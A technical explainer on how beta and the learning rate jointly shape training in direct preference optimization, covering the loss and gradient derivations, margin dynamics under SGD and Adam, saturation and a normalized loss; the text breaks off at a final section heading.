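# How beta and the learning rate interact when tuning direct preference optimization

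## What beta and the learning rate do in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model judged better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function.

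The method spread quickly to open models such as Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models that still used it, and describes it as a way to get a solid model, though not the best one.

Beta (β) is a coefficient in the DPO loss, usually described as the strength of the pull towards the model's starting point. The learning rate (η) scales every adjustment the optimizer makes to the model's parameters. Both affect how far the finished model ends up from where it began.

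### Preference pairs, the reference model and the loss

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, which documents a widely used implementation in the TRL library, gives a minimal preference pair: the prompt "The sky is", the preferred continuation "blue" and the rejected continuation "green". Real pairs are longer. The Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues trained on has 170,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate replies and a label showing which one a human preferred. In most newer datasets, a strong language model chooses the preferred reply.

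DPO also needs a reference model. This is usually a fixed copy of the model as it stood before DPO began, so at the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical. The copy serves as an anchor. A reward learned from a limited set of comparisons is accurate only for text resembling those comparisons, and a model that strays far from its starting point can collect high scores for bad answers or collapse onto a few stock replies. RLHF therefore maximizes a reward minus a penalty for straying:

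average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence in the penalty measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for each answer to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer.

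Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to this problem. The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for that answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another is σ(difference in rewards). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. Both answers share a prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and the difference in rewards can be computed from β and the two language models' probabilities.

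Write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one. The margin is

Δ = [log π(y_w) − log π_ref(y_w)] − [log π(y_l) − log π_ref(y_l)]

where π is the trained model's probability for an answer to the given prompt and π_ref the reference model's. The loss on one pair is

−log σ(βΔ)

and training lowers its average over the dataset. Beta and the margin enter only as the product u = βΔ, the scaled margin.

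Suppose the preferred and rejected answers are each about a hundred tokens long, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −120 and −115, so the rejected answer starts out more likely. Before the first step, Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whatever the value of β. Later in training, the log-probabilities are −122 and −127. The preferred answer has lost 2 and the rejected answer has lost 12, so Δ = −2 − (−12) = 10. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss has dropped to 0.313. The loss fell even though the preferred answer became less probable, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically works this way, by suppressing rejected answers more than by promoting preferred ones.

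### What beta is supposed to control

In the RLHF objective, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. β in DPO is usually read the same way, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference and a smaller β lets it move further away. Hugging Face's manual describes it this way, as does *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate β for each pair and treats β as the strength of the anchor to the reference. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors after post-training, also describes cutting β from 0.20 to 0.05 as loosening the anchor. In its tests, that cut raised the number of confident hallucinations from 1,595 to 1,701 over 22,267 queries. The direction is consistent with the usual reading, though the increase is under 7 percent.

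If 80 percent of annotators prefer y_w and 20 percent prefer y_l, the average loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.8, which means βΔ = log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The best margin Δ is therefore 1.39/β, so halving β doubles it. The table lists this target margin beside the loss on the worked pair, with that pair's margin held at 10.

| β | Scaled margin βΔ at Δ = 10 | Loss at Δ = 10 | Best margin if 80% prefer y_w |
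|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 138.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.313 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.007 | 2.8 |

A margin of 10 is far above the target at β = 0.5 but only a small fraction of it at β = 0.01. The middle columns also show that the same model gets very different losses under different values of β, so the loss alone doesn't show how far a model has moved.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains that if annotators' judgments are noisy, the β in the loss equals the KL penalty divided by the scale of the noise. The penalty and the noise scale cannot be separated using the preference data. The usual formulation sets the noise scale to one, so β looks like a pure penalty.

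All of this describes the optimum of the objective, the model that training would reach if it ran to convergence. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) considered a pair in which one answer always wins. The Bradley–Terry model can represent that certainty only with an infinite difference in rewards, so the optimal model gives the losing answer a probability of zero for every value of β. They point out that small samples make this common. If the true preference is 80 to 20 but the dataset records only a few verdicts, those verdicts can easily be unanimous. A typical preference dataset records one verdict per pair, so a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would have no finite target margin, whether β is 0.5 or 0.01.

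A real run never gets there, because it stops after a fixed number of passes over the data, commonly between one and three. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as extra regularization against overfitting. With unanimous labels, it provides much of the regularization usually attributed to β. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his RLHF book, that DPO "steps exactly to the solution set by the β term" and that the KL distance is in this sense static. This is true of the point the steps lead towards, but it doesn't describe how far a given run gets.

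A value of β corresponds to a particular KL divergence only for a given model at a given point in its training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three related losses, including DPO. The KL divergence after one pass over the data clearly depended on β, as expected, but it also kept rising during that pass. With smaller values of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter runs mostly reached their best win rate, as judged by GPT-4, after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence grew. The smallest model also reached much higher divergences than the larger ones at the same β.

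### What the learning rate controls

How far a model has come by a given moment depends on the size of its steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of pairs, computes their average loss, and from that the gradient g, which records for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then moves the parameters θ in the opposite direction:

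θ ← θ − ηg

In SGD, each step is proportional to both the learning rate and the gradient, so halving every gradient at the same learning rate halves the length of each step.

Adam-type optimizers weaken that dependence. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by η × m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter with consistently large gradients therefore moves about as far as one with consistently small gradients. RMSprop, an older relative, performs the same division but in its basic form uses the current gradient in place of m. AdamW is Adam with a separately applied weight decay, a slight shrinking of the parameters at every step. (Software usually names the constants that govern Adam's two running averages beta1 and beta2. They have nothing to do with the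 β of DPO.)

Few runs hold the learning rate constant. During warm-up it rises from zero to its peak, because Adam's running averages are based on only a few batches at first and a full-sized step would be risky. It then usually decays, often linearly to zero. The learning rate listed in a recipe is normally the peak, so two recipes with the same listed rate can differ a good deal in how far they move the weights. Linear decay to zero, for example, halves the sum of the learning rates over the run compared with a constant rate.

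If the whole gradient vector is longer than a set threshold, gradient clipping scales it down to that threshold before the optimizer uses it. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged.

A useful measure for DPO is the effective step size, or how much one update changes the margin Δ. It depends on the nominal learning rate η, the gradient, the optimizer's rescaling, the schedule and any clipping. DPO works only with small values of η. Lambert recalls in his book chapter that after the method's release practitioners needed some time to find data and settings that worked, and he singles out "surprisingly low learning rates". TRL's current default is a peak of 1e-6 (one millionth), a fiftieth of the default in the general-purpose training library on which TRL builds. Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for adapters,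 which are small sets of added parameters trained while the original ones stay fixed. TRL also defaults to β = 0.1, AdamW, linear decay without warm-up, clipping at 1 and three passes over the data.

### The original settings

Two of those defaults match the 2023 paper. Unless they noted otherwise, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, a batch size of 64, and RMSprop with a learning rate of 1e-6, warmed up linearly over 150 steps. For summarizing Reddit posts, they raised β to 0.5 and kept the other settings.

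These numbers were a reasonable starting point, but the paper does not present them as the result of a careful search. On the summarization task, DPO won about 61 percent of comparisons against human-written summaries, while PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, won 57 percent. The paper notes that β was not meaningfully tuned and that the result might understate what DPO could do. It does vary β on a smaller task, training a GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. It tries 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, checks each run every 100 steps until it converges, and plots the reward against the KL divergence. The purpose was to compare DPO with other methods across a range of divergences, which only requires that different values of β produce different points on the plot, whatever the reason they differ.

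When Rafailov and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the learning rate, they lowered the objective's target margin. They also changed the gradient, because β multiplies it, though Adam-type optimizers partly mask this effect. Kruzhilov argues that the usual reading of β has hidden this second role. Trying several values of β at one fixed learning rate changes both the target and the speed of training, so one value may perform best because of the preference trade-off it sets or because of how fast the model trains.

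## How beta changes the step under plain gradient descent

β appears twice in the gradient of the DPO loss, once as a multiplier and once inside the logistic function, and the two appearances have different effects.

### The gradient of the loss

The loss on one pair, −log σ(βΔ), equals log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to the margin is −βσ(−βΔ), and the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

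∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) ∇Δ

The vector ∇Δ points in the direction that increases the margin fastest. The reference model never changes, so ∇Δ is the gradient of log π(y_w) minus the gradient of log π(y_l), and it contains no β. An SGD step moves the parameters by ηβσ(−βΔ)∇Δ.

The β in front scales the step, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling η. The β inside σ controls how large Δ must grow before learning from a pair nearly stops. The factor σ(−βΔ) starts at 1/2, because Δ starts at 0, and shrinks towards 0 as βΔ grows. When βΔ reaches 5, the factor is below 0.007 and the pair is close to saturation, meaning it contributes almost no further gradient.

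At the start of training, βσ(−βΔ) is 0.5 for β = 1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01, so the larger β gives a gradient a hundred times stronger. Once the margin Δ is 10, the values are 0.000045 for β = 1 and 0.0048 for β = 0.01, so the smaller β now gives the stronger gradient, again by a factor of about a hundred.

Rafailov and colleagues gave this gradient in the original DPO paper and interpreted σ(−βΔ) as a weight on each example, larger when the model ranks the two answers wrongly. They found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives that β also changes both the weighting of the pairs and the size of the gradient in a related loss, which has no reference model and divides each log-probability by the answer's length.

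Kruzhilov shows that the same multiplier appears in any loss of the form −log F(βΔ), where F is a smooth, increasing curve that turns a margin into a probability. With the normal distribution's curve in place of σ, the starting gradient is about 1.6 times larger but still proportional to β. The IPO loss, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO, instead penalizes the squared distance between Δ and a target of 1/(2β). Its derivative at the start is −1/β, so a smaller β makes the first steps larger.

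### One pair followed through time

A change in the parameters alters the margin by approximately the dot product of that change with ∇Δ. For an SGD step on the pair itself, the result is ηβσ(−βΔ) times K, where K is the squared length of ∇Δ. The length enters squared because it affects both how far the parameters move and how strongly the margin responds. If the steps are small enough to treat time t, counted in steps, as continuous, then

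dΔ/dt = ηβK σ(−βΔ)

Now suppose that K stays constant. Multiplying both sides by β turns this into an equation for the scaled margin u = βΔ:

du/dt = ηβ²K σ(−u) = ηβ²K / (1 + e^u)

Moving the u terms to one side gives (1 + e^u) du = ηβ²K dt. Integrating from u = 0 at t = 0 yields

u + e^u − 1 = ηβ²Kt

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, and Kruzhilov derived equivalent solutions. Late in training the exponential dominates, and Δ is roughly (1/β) log(ηβ²Kt). The margin keeps growing, but each further gain of a fixed size multiplies the number of steps needed by a constant factor. K is exactly constant when the margin is a linear function of the parameters, as in the simplified model that *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) uses to analyse DPO. In a real language model, treating K as constant is an approximation.

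In this solution, "effective step size" can mean either ηβ or ηβ². While u is small, σ(−u) is close to 1/2 and the margin is about ηβKt/2, so its early speed depends on ηβ. The loss depends only on u, whose whole path depends on ηβ². Halving β therefore requires doubling η to keep the margin's initial speed, or quadrupling η to keep the loss curve. With η quadrupled, the two runs have the same loss at every step, but the run with the smaller β has twice the margin.

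The table gives the final margin after 200 training steps, both when η stays fixed as β changes and when η rises as β falls. In both cases, ηK = 10 at β = 0.1.

| β | Δ with η fixed | Δ with η proportional to 1/β | Δ with η proportional to 1/β² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 79 | 290 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

With η fixed, the margin is largest at β = 0.1, the middle value. At β = 0.01 the model has barely begun to learn the pair; the scaled margin is about 0.1, and the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.646. At β = 1 the scaled margin is 7.6 and the pair is saturated. Someone using this sweep to test how tightly β holds the model to its reference would conclude that 0.01 holds it more tightly than 0.1, the reverse of the usual account. Scaling η as 1/β restores the expected order. Scaling it as 1/β² does too, and also makes the three losses equal, at 0.054,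 while the margins span a factor of a hundred.

The same solution gives the β that produces the largest margin at a fixed learning rate. Setting the derivative of Δ with respect to β to zero gives u = 2 exactly, so the best β is √((1 + e²)/(ηKt)), or about 2.9/√(ηKt). In the example, the best β is 0.065, with a margin of 31. Quadrupling either the learning rate or the number of steps would halve the best β. The best β therefore depends on the training budget as well as the preferences in the data.

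Gradient descent takes discrete steps, and at β = 1 its results differ visibly from those of the continuous equation. The first step would raise the margin from 0 to 5, whereas the equation gives only 2.2 after one step. Saturation then slows the discrete run so much that it ends at about 7.7, close to the table's 7.6. Xu and colleagues make a similar general point that a finite learning rate changes the numbers but not the qualitative behaviour.

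### Many pairs that share parameters

In a real run, training on one pair also moves the margins of others. Write K_ki for the dot product of ∇Δ_k and ∇Δ_i, which measures how much a step on pair i moves the margin of pair k. For a batch of B pairs, the equation for pair k becomes

dΔ_k/dt = (ηβ/B) Σ_i K_ki σ(−βΔ_i)

where the sum runs over the batch. Some of the K_ki can be negative, and then learning one pair reduces the margin of another. Xu and colleagues show that pairs with small margins increasingly dominate the sum, because well-learned pairs have almost no weight left. To fit their one-pair curve to full training runs, they needed an effective coefficient between roughly 1/4.4 and 1/1.9 of the nominal β.

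The scaling still holds despite this complication. Multiplying the equation by β gives an equation for the scaled margins in which η and β appear only as ηβ². If the K_ki stay constant, runs with the same ηβ² and the same sequence of batches follow the same loss curve, however many pairs there are. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) gives a compatible description. It approximates the model as linear in its parameters around its starting point, which turns DPO into logistic regression, with β times ∇Δ at the starting point as each pair's features. β therefore enters once when a step changes the parameters and again when that change is converted into a change in the scaled margin.

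The rule is older than DPO. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) studied models whose output is multiplied by a constant α, and divided the loss by α² to keep training on a comparable time scale. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) divides the learning rate by α² instead, which is equivalent. For classifiers with a β inside the loss, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, defined ηβ² as the effective learning rate and showed that early learning curves coincide when plotted against ηβ²t if the models start with the same scaled outputs. DPO meets this condition because every scaled margin starts at zero.

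A theorem about DPO itself has the same scaling. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed a toy model with a separate adjustable score for each possible answer, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients over uniformly sampled pairs. They set the learning rate to 1/(β² × the number of answers). After T steps, βΔ differs from the true difference in rewards by at most 0.588^T for every pair of answers, regardless of β.

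These results do not settle how η should vary with β in a large model, because they rely on constant gradients or a very simple model. Reaching u = 1 takes a margin of 1 at β = 1 and a margin of 100 at β = 0.01. The parameters have to move about a hundred times further at β = 0.01, so ∇Δ is more likely to change along the way. Agarwala and colleagues found that the number of steps before the constant-gradient approximation breaks down is proportional to 1/(ηβ), so at matched ηβ² it breaks down sooner for smaller β. The best learning rate they found for an image classifier at each β scaled as 1/β rather than 1/β². They suggest that the best rate makes nonlinear effects appear as early as possible without making training unstable.

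The same change happens in DPO. Kruzhilov used logged gradients to estimate the length of the batch-averaged ∇Δ in two SGD runs. The length rose from about 250 to at least 360 by the end of the first pass over the data, so its square roughly doubled. The estimate combines many pairs and relies on an average margin, so it is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

### A model of where training stops

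The one-pair solution describes a pair that keeps learning indefinitely. Kruzhilov's model instead assumes that learning on a pair effectively ends when its margin grows too slowly to matter. Each step raises the margin by ηKβσ(−βΔ), and the pair stalls when this falls below some small threshold δ. Dividing both sides by ηK gives the stopping condition

βσ(−βΔ) = τ, with τ = δ/(ηK)

The quantity τ is the stopping tolerance. Writing σ(−βΔ) as 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)) and solving for the margin gives

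Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

The left side of the stopping condition is largest at the start of training, where it equals β/2. If β is 2τ or less, the pair meets the stopping condition before training begins, so the model never learns from it. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, as β increases, Δ* rises steeply to a peak and then declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β.

Δ* peaks where its derivative with respect to β is zero. With v = β/τ − 1, this condition is log v = 1 + 1/v, which has a single solution at v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.59τ, where the margin is about 0.278/τ. With τ = 0.005, for example, the dead zone ends at β = 0.01 and the largest margin, about 56, is at β = 0.023. The margin then falls to 29 at β = 0.1 and 5.3 at β = 1. Doubling the learning rate halves τ, which halves the β at the peak and doubles the largest margin.

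The tolerance stands for random variation between batches, a decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. Kruzhilov describes the model as a coarse account of where training stops. The model covers only one pair and assumes that the run lasts long enough for the pair to reach Δ*, which can take many steps near the peak. With τ = 0.005 and ηK = 10, the pair would need more than 700 steps to reach the margin of 56. After 200 steps, its margin would be only about 20.

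The assumption that δ is the same for every β is also questionable. Batch-to-batch variation moves the margin through gradients that are also scaled by β, so at the start of training it shrinks with β just as the systematic movement does. On its own, it would not create a dead zone. The limited number of steps explains weak learning at small β more directly, and the one-pair solution already includes it. In that solution, the margin at small β is about ηβKt/2, which is small but never zero. Kruzhilov accepts that the dead zone is not absolute and that runs with a very small β stop early because their updates are weak, not because the loss has saturated.

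At a fixed learning rate, both models predict a rise and then a fall as β increases, which is the general shape of Kruzhilov's SGD sweep. They differ in how the peak moves with the learning rate, so a sweep at a single learning rate cannot distinguish them. Quadrupling η halves the β at the peak in the one-pair solution and divides it by four in the stopping model.

### Why similar losses can hide different margins

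The stopping condition can also be written as σ(−u) = δ/(ηβK). Two runs with the same ηβ therefore stall at the same scaled margin u and the same loss, though their actual margins are inversely proportional to β. Kruzhilov uses this to explain why the loss curves of several such pairs nearly coincided. The run with the larger β leads at first because the two margins grow at the same speed, which makes its u larger. It saturates sooner, and the run with the smaller β catches up.

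In the one-pair solution, two runs have the same loss throughout only if their ηβ² matches. The difference comes from the stopping rule. Without a stopping rule, a run with twice the β and the same ηβ keeps a lead in u that approaches log 2, about 0.69. In the earlier example, β = 0.1 and ηK = 10 give a loss of 0.50 after 10 steps, while β = 0.2 and ηK = 5 give 0.37. After 200 steps the losses are 0.054 and 0.026, which would look close on a plot, although the first is still about double the second. Kruzhilov calls matched ηβ necessary but not sufficient for overlapping curves. Matching ηβ is not strictly necessary while K is constant, since matching ηβ² makes the curves identical from the first step.

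Disagreement in the labels can also bring the losses together, because it gives u a finite target that is the same for every β (1.39 in the earlier example of 80 percent agreement). Xu and colleagues show that training settles at this target when averaged over label noise. Any two runs that reach it have the same expected loss, whatever their β and η.

Reaching the target may take too long, though. Near the target, the remaining gap in u shrinks at a rate of ηβ²Kp(1 − p) per step, where p is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With ηK = 10 and p = 0.2, the gap falls to about a third of its size in roughly 60 steps at β = 0.1, but takes roughly 6,000 steps at β = 0.01, which could be far more than a typical run has.

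### Dividing beta out of the loss

Kruzhilov proposes a loss without the β in front. It subtracts the starting value, log 2, from the DPO loss and divides by β:

L_norm = [−log σ(βΔ) − log 2] / β = (1/β) log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2)

This is the centered-softplus loss. For a given positive β, it has the same minimizer as the DPO loss. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number cannot change which of two models has the lower average loss, so any model that minimizes one also minimizes the other. The gradient becomes

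∇L_norm = −σ(−βΔ) ∇Δ

and its multiplier at the start is 1/2 for every β. The β inside σ remains, so β still decides when a pair saturates.

SGD on this loss with learning rate η_norm takes exactly the same steps as SGD on the DPO loss with learning rate η if

η_norm = βη

A DPO run with β = 0.01 and η = 0.001 is equivalent to a normalized run with η_norm = 0.00001. This holds for any K and any number of pairs, because the two gradients differ only by the constant factor β. If the DPO run uses gradient clipping, the normalized run needs a threshold 1/β times as large, because its gradient is 1/β times as long.

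Changing β at a fixed η_norm is the same as scaling η as 1/β in the original loss. The middle column of margins in the table (79, 29 and 5.3) is therefore also a sweep of the normalized loss at one learning rate. In this sweep, the margin falls steadily as β rises. At very small β it approaches a limit of η_norm·Kt/2, which is 100 in the example, because 200 steps of that size cannot move it further. Giving every β the same curve of u would require dividing the original loss by β², as in the rescaling of Chizat and colleagues.

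The normalized loss is also more informative about the margin. At Δ = 10, the DPO loss for β = 0.01 is about twice that for β = 0.1, while the normalized values are −4.9 and −3.8. These still differ, so comparisons across values of β remain approximate. Two runs with the same u have the same DPO loss, but their normalized losses are inversely proportional to β.

As β approaches zero, the normalized loss tends to the straight line −Δ/2, while the original loss flattens to the constant log 2 and provides no gradient. The straight line never saturates and has no minimum, so only the learning rate, the schedule and the length of training limit how far the model moves. Kruzhilov treats this as a limiting case and doesn't recommend it as a default.

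The conversion η_norm = βη is specific to plain gradient descent and does not carry over to Adam-type optimizers.

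## What Adam-type optimizers cancel and what they leave

Most DPO runs on language models use an Adam-type optimizer, which divides the gradient by its typical size, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant barely changes the step. The β in front of the DPO gradient is such a constant. The division removes only part of the effect of the β inside the logistic function, because σ(−βΔ) varies between pairs and during training.

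### How the factor in front cancels

Write the gradient of a batch as g = βh, where h contains everything except the β in front: the logistic weights and the gradients of the margins. Adam's running average of gradients is then β times the same average of h, and its running average of squared gradients is β² times the average of h². Call these two averages m_h and v_h. Kruzhilov substitutes them into Adam's update:

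step = η βm_h / (β√v_h + ε) = η m_h / (√v_h + ε/β)

If ε were zero, the factor β would cancel out of Adam's update. Adam corrects both averages for their short history at the start of a run, so on the first step m_h/√v_h would be 1 or −1 for every parameter with a non-zero gradient. Each of those parameters would move by η, whether β was 0.01 or 1.

Under Adam, therefore, switching from the DPO loss to the normalized loss requires no change in the learning rate. Applying the SGD conversion η_norm = βη at β = 0.01 would make the steps a hundred times too small.

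The cancellation is a general property of Adam. Kingma and Ba pointed out in *Adam* (2014) that rescaling the gradients by c multiplies both the first average and the square root of the second by c, so c cancels in their ratio. They also showed that a step is usually no larger than about η per parameter. With a peak learning rate of 1e-6 and linear decay to zero over 477 steps, a parameter can travel at most about 0.00024, whatever the value of β. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that the invariance also holds when each parameter's gradient is scaled by its own positive factor, as long as each factor is the same at every step. β is constant within a run, but the logistic weight is not.

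Dividing by the size of the gradients cancels the factor. Momentum averages gradients without this division, so it does not cancel the factor, and Agarwala and colleagues note that a rescaling similar to their ηβ² also exists for momentum. Their finding that the best learning rate scales as 1/β comes mainly from SGD theory and experiments, so it does not transfer directly to AdamW.

In *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested the invariance by multiplying the loss of a 110-layer image classifier by 10 and by 100. With AdamW and ε = 1e-8, the best learning rate and weight decay stayed the same. Both changed with an older form of Adam that adds the weight-decay term to the gradient. This older form would have the same problem in DPO. Adding a decay term λθ to the preference gradient βh gives β(h + (λ/β)θ), so cutting β tenfold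 makes the decay ten times stronger relative to the preference gradient. AdamW avoids this by applying the decay separately.

*Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) divides a translation model's output scores by a temperature T during training, then multiplies the loss by T because the division alters the gradients. T corresponds to 1/β, so multiplying by T is the same correction as dividing the DPO loss by β. With an Adam-type optimizer, this constant correction is nearly redundant.

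### How small beta must be before the cancellation fails

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) explains that the constant ε, usually about 1e-8, stops Adam from being perfectly scale-invariant and dominates the denominator once gradients fall below it. The paper proposes a variant, Adam-atan2, that replaces the division with an arctangent function and needs no ε. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), averaging over the batch made gradients so small that Adam lost its invariance to the scale of the loss, and reducing ε to 6.25e-10 or lower prevented this.

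In DPO, lowering β has the same effect as raising ε, because the two enter the step only as ε/β. Kruzhilov defines the critical value as

β_crit = ε/√v_h

At β = β_crit, the two terms in the denominator are equal and the step is half its full size. In general, the step is 1/(1 + β_crit/β) of its full size, so at β = 9β_crit it is 10 percent below full size. This gradual change is consistent with the smooth deviation that *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) describes for Adam with a positive ε. Far below β_crit, the step is approximately (ηβ/ε)m_h, which is proportional to β, as in SGD. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) likewise states that Adam turns into SGD as ε and the learning rate grow together.

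To estimate β_crit, Kruzhilov divided the logged norm of the full gradient by β and by the square root of the number of trainable parameters, which approximates √v_h for a typical parameter. The two runs trained adapters, one on Qwen3-4B with UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged answers, and the other on Mamba-2 with a version of the Anthropic dialogue data.

| Run | Trainable parameters | Gradient length ÷ β at the start | β_crit at the start | β_crit at the end |
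|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 33.0 million | 89 | 6.5e-7 | 4.4e-8 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, Anthropic dialogues | 13.5 million | 3.4 | 1.1e-5 | 1.8e-9 |

The usual range of β, 0.01 to 0.2, lies far above all of these values. At β = 0.01, ε shortens Mamba-2's first steps by about 0.1 percent and Qwen's by less than 0.01 percent. The thresholds fell during training because the gradients grew. AdamW runs learn very slowly when β is near or below its starting threshold.

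The estimate treats all parameters alike, but parameters with unusually small gradients have higher thresholds. It is also based only on adapter training. Full training of a model with four billion parameters would make the square root about 11 times larger, so if the gradient had the same length as in the Qwen run, β_crit would be about 7e-6. A larger ε is a more realistic cause of problems. With ε = 1e-6, Mamba-2's starting threshold would be about 0.001, and its first steps would be 10 percent too short at β = 0.01.

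### Saturation still depends on beta

Once the optimizer cancels the front factor β, β no longer affects how fast the margin Δ grows at the start, but it still determines when that growth slows. Suppose Δ grows by 0.1 per step. When βΔ reaches 3, the pair's logistic weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047, and the pair is close to saturation. That takes 30 steps at β = 1, 300 at β = 0.1 and 3,000 at β = 0.01, with margins of 3, 30 and 300. Doubling the learning rate would halve all three times. Whether a run saturates therefore depends on the product of η, β and the number of steps, or, with a schedule, on β times the sum of the learning rates.

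The figure of 0.1 is illustrative but plausible. Kruzhilov's gradient logs for Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, imply that one full first step of Adam at η = 1e-6 would raise the average margin in its own batch by about 0.5. Later steps raise the margin less, because successive batches push many parameters in conflicting directions.

One pass over the 61,054 training pairs of UltraFeedback takes 477 steps at a batch size of 128. If the margin grows by 0.1 per step, a run with β = 1 would be close to saturation after 6 percent of the pass, and a run with β = 0.1 after 63 percent. With β = 0.01, the scaled margin would end at 0.48 and the logistic weight at 0.38. Lowering β further to 0.001 would keep the weight near 0.5 throughout, but would change the run much less than lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01. Below some value of β, the margin depends almost entirely on the learning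 rate and the number of steps.

Adam also changes the scaling rule for whole loss curves. Suppose ∇Δ stays constant for every pair, ε is negligible, and the run uses neither clipping nor weight decay. Each Adam step is then η times a quantity that depends only on the history of the scaled margins, so the margins are proportional to η and the scaled margins to ηβ. Two runs with the same ηβ and the same batches therefore have the same loss at every step, whereas under SGD they would need the same ηβ². If β is halved under Adam, η can stay the same to keep the margin's initial speed, but it must double to keep the loss curve.

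At a fixed learning rate, this restores the usual interpretation of β. Kruzhilov notes that Adam largely removes the dead zone and the peak and leaves a margin roughly proportional to 1/β. This proportionality holds only if the run is long enough to saturate, and at small β the margin levels off instead. Adam runs on HelpSteer3 with the normalized loss, all at η = 1e-6, followed the predicted order. The runs with β = 0 and β = 0.002 learned most aggressively, and the one with β = 0.015 was comparatively weak. The run with β = 0, in which no pair ever saturates, was the least stable.

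### Which pairs the batch learns from

β also changes the direction of the step. Take three pairs in one batch with margins of −20, 0 and 20, so that the model has moved the wrong way on one pair, not at all on another and the right way on the last. The table shows each pair's share of the total logistic weight.

| β | Δ = −20 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
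| 1 | 67% | 33% | almost 0% |

With β = 0.01, the three pairs have nearly equal weight, so training keeps widening the margin on the pair where the model already favours the preferred answer. With β = 1, that pair has a negligible effect. Adam receives the gradient after the loss has weighted and combined the pairs, so neither dividing by √v nor changing the learning rate can restore the relative weights they had at β = 0.01.

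Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, isolated this kind of effect in forecasting. They trained a small model on three sources of sine waves whose typical sizes were in the ratio 1 to √10 to 10, using a squared-error loss that gave the largest source a hundred times the weight of the smallest. The model learned the largest source 50 times faster. The disparity persisted when they matched the whole gradient's length to that of an evenly weighted run, but disappeared when they removed the unequal weights. They used SGD for this test, but matching the gradient's length removes a common factor much as Adam does.

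In DPO, all preference pairs have equal weight on the first step, and their weights spread apart as the scaled margins do. Two runs with different β can therefore begin with identical Adam steps and later weight the pairs differently.

Agarwala and colleagues trained image classifiers with SGD and swept the learning rate separately at each β. Accuracy still depended strongly on β, which is some evidence that β matters beyond the learning rate. The best β was about 0.01 for a network without batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside a network, and about 10 for one with it.

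### How long Adam's averages last

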